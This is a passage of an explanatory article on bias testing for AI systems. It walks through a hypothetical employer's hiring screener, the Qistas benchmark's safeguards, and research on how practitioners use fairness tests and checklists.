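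Qistas mostly measures equal treatment, so it cannot show that a model's answers are good. Its designers will publish response rates next to the results so that a model does not look fair merely because it refuses everyone. They leave out disputed factual questions and any test that would require them to write down a sectarian stereotype as an answer. Both designers belong to the team building Iraq's national language model, which they may later test with Qistas. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that fixing the hypotheses in advance is one safeguard against it.

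### Testing the system in use

If engineers adjust a model until its score improves, the improvement is not evidence that the harm has fallen. Islam found that edits that narrowed the targeted gap between messages made the messages less alike, according to independent judges. The employer should therefore run the old and new screeners on applications the engineers have not used, in the form the company receives them.

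The report should give the numbers for each group, because the stricter threshold and the new labels both produce a gap of zero. It should also count how many people gained and lost. A total of 16 could mean that four more people passed, or that six more did while two who had previously passed were rejected. The count should include people whose result did not change, because leaving them out would make a fix that rarely changes anything look powerful.

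Someone also has to decide how far through the hiring process to follow the applicants. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a measure closer to the real harm is better evidence about that harm but harder to connect to the model. Who gets an interview depends largely on the screener, while who gets a job offer also depends on managers. If managers turn down all four additional interviewees from group B, the screener is fairer but none of the four has gained a job. The employer needs the numbers for both interviews and offers to see that the interview stage is the next problem to fix.

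### Consulting people and considering no system

Blodgett and colleagues object that improving a system's data or model takes for granted that the system should exist and leaves the decisions to technologists. They recommend asking how communities find out about a system, whether they resist it, what they lose when it works badly, and whether it gives more power to institutions that oppress them.

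Hamidi and colleagues studied transgender people's experiences with software that recognises gender automatically. Equal error rates for men and women would not address the objection of someone who doesn't want software to assign them a gender at all. A developer could learn of that objection by asking people, and could respond by letting users state their own gender or by not recording it.

People from the affected groups can also improve the test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that few researchers who wrote their own prompts had other stakeholders evaluate those prompts. They praise an exception from 2020, in which native speakers of African-American English and people who switch between dialects judged the prompts.

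The employer could talk to rejected applicants and to staff from group B. Suppose they explain that the application form has no space for qualifications earned abroad. The screener then receives less information about applicants who have such qualifications, and the employer should change the form before retraining the screener.

The employer could also stop using the screener and have people read the applications. That isn't necessarily fairer, since the managers' old ratings caused the problem. Before switching, the employer could ask the managers to judge a set of past applications and calculate the same figures for their decisions. If they also select only 12 of the 20 qualified people from group B, removing the screener would not help those applicants.

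### The same fixes for a different harm

Now suppose the complaint is about text. The same language model writes a short summary of each candidate and tends to describe people from group B as loyal but unambitious, whatever their résumés contain. This is a representational harm even if they all get interviews. A good outcome would be summaries that reflect what each person has done.

| Fix | If the harm is lost interviews | If the harm is stereotyped summaries |
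|---|---|---|
| Weaker stereotypes | Fails, because group B gains no interviews | Promising, but needs a test on real summaries |
| Stricter threshold for A | Fails, because ten people lose and nobody gains | Has no effect on the text |
| New labels | Promising, but needs more hiring rounds | Has no effect on the text |

The fix that did nothing for interviews is now the only candidate, but its score of 0.05 isn't enough to show that it works, because the engineer trained the model to improve that score. The employer could mix 200 summaries from the old model with 200 from the new one and ask readers, including people from group B, to mark the stereotyped ones without knowing which model wrote them. If they marked 60 of the old summaries and 20 of the new, the fix would have reduced the harm, even though the screener still selected only 12 of the 20 qualified people. If they marked 60 of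 each, the fix would have improved only the test score.

An employer with both problems needs two fixes and two measures, reported separately.

### What practitioners do with bias tests

People who evaluate products often find published tests unsuitable. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models, half of them at large technology companies. No more than one or two of them used any given published test. All 12 had rejected tests because they were not specific enough. One, for example, needed tests of situations that arise at work rather than in ordinary chat. Half were uncomfortable with public datasets because a model may have been trained on the questions and answers.

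Some participants had trouble interpreting the results. One described ending up with a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Van der Wal's question about what counts as a low score therefore matters in practice. Harvey and colleagues suggest that test designers explain what a result of 0.3 or 0.8 means and publish typical results for comparison. They also recommend building tests from separate parts that a company can adapt, as long as it checks that the adapted test still measures the right thing.

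Several participants gave low priority to measuring a harm if they could not already see how to reduce it. This is understandable when time is limited, but it reverses the procedure by letting the available fixes determine which harms the company investigates. A harm without a known fix may still be a reason to restrict a product or not release it, and the company cannot consider those options unless it has investigated the harm.

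Other obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the tests. Some companies could not send customers' data to outside tools or lacked a licence for a dataset. One participant's organisation preferred a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but it was unclear how to turn a large benchmark into such a list.

The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and interviewed only one. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who had struggled with published tests may have been more willing to talk.

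### Missing data and cost

The employer's table contains two kinds of information that a real employer often lacks. The first is which rejected applicants were qualified. The employer never sees these applicants do the job, so it would have to give the work test to at least a sample of them.

The check also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Employers may not ask, and applicants may prefer not to answer. Employers commonly guess from names instead, but Dev and colleagues warn that this can misidentify people. It can also hide a disparity. Suppose the guesses are right 80% of the time, and the errors are unrelated to who is selected. The 26 qualified people labeled as group B would then include ten from group A. The selection rates would appear to be 78% for A and 68% for B, so a true gap of 20 points would look like one of about ten. If the screener itself responds to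 names, the guesses could instead exaggerate the gap.

Careful testing also takes a lot of work. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to have people judge 600 responses from each of up to 12 models. With two people rating each response, that is up to 14,400 judgements, or about 576 hours at 25 an hour. They have not yet recruited independent raters and will start with the tests a computer can score. A small employer could not do this for every software update, but it could still compare the old and new screeners on past applications, which would have been enough to reject two of the three fixes.

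Time pressure can also limit fairness work. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), the leader of a public health team says they would like to begin fairness work when they collect data, but the government will not wait long for a model. A data scientist at a consultancy says, "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it."

### Disagreement and the evidence on checklists

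A procedure can expose a disagreement without settling it. One manager may want qualified people to have equal chances, while another wants the workforce to match the local population. Writing down their aims can show them that they need different measures, but somebody still has to choose between them. Michael Madaio and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed a fairness checklist with practitioners. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes their view that a procedure alone cannot overcome conflicts between values. An earlier summary of the same work, in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, mentions that engineers who raise concerns may face negative social consequences. An employee who reports that a fix has failed may therefore need some protection from the people who built it.

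Companies do more of this work than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, or had done so only after a public scandal. Since 2023, many participants have described established procedures. But a few studies of regulated fields, including human resources, found that organisations listed fairness testing as a formal requirement without assigning people with the expertise to do it. Other studies report a worry that documentation will become an exercise in compliance.

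Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they provide little evidence about whether the new procedures reduce harm. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, found a similar gap in 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, such as checklists, software and documentation templates. Most evaluations examined whether people found a tool easy to use, often in small laboratory studies, and few examined whether it changed how people developed AI or what their systems did.

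Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education, where researchers have long tested whether a new curriculum improves results, not just whether teachers like it. A company with many recruitment teams could run a similar trial by choosing half of them at random to follow the six steps, then comparing how many qualified applicants from each demographic group got interviews. If the numbers were the same in both halves, the procedure would have failed by its own standard, even if the teams had filled in the forms carefully.
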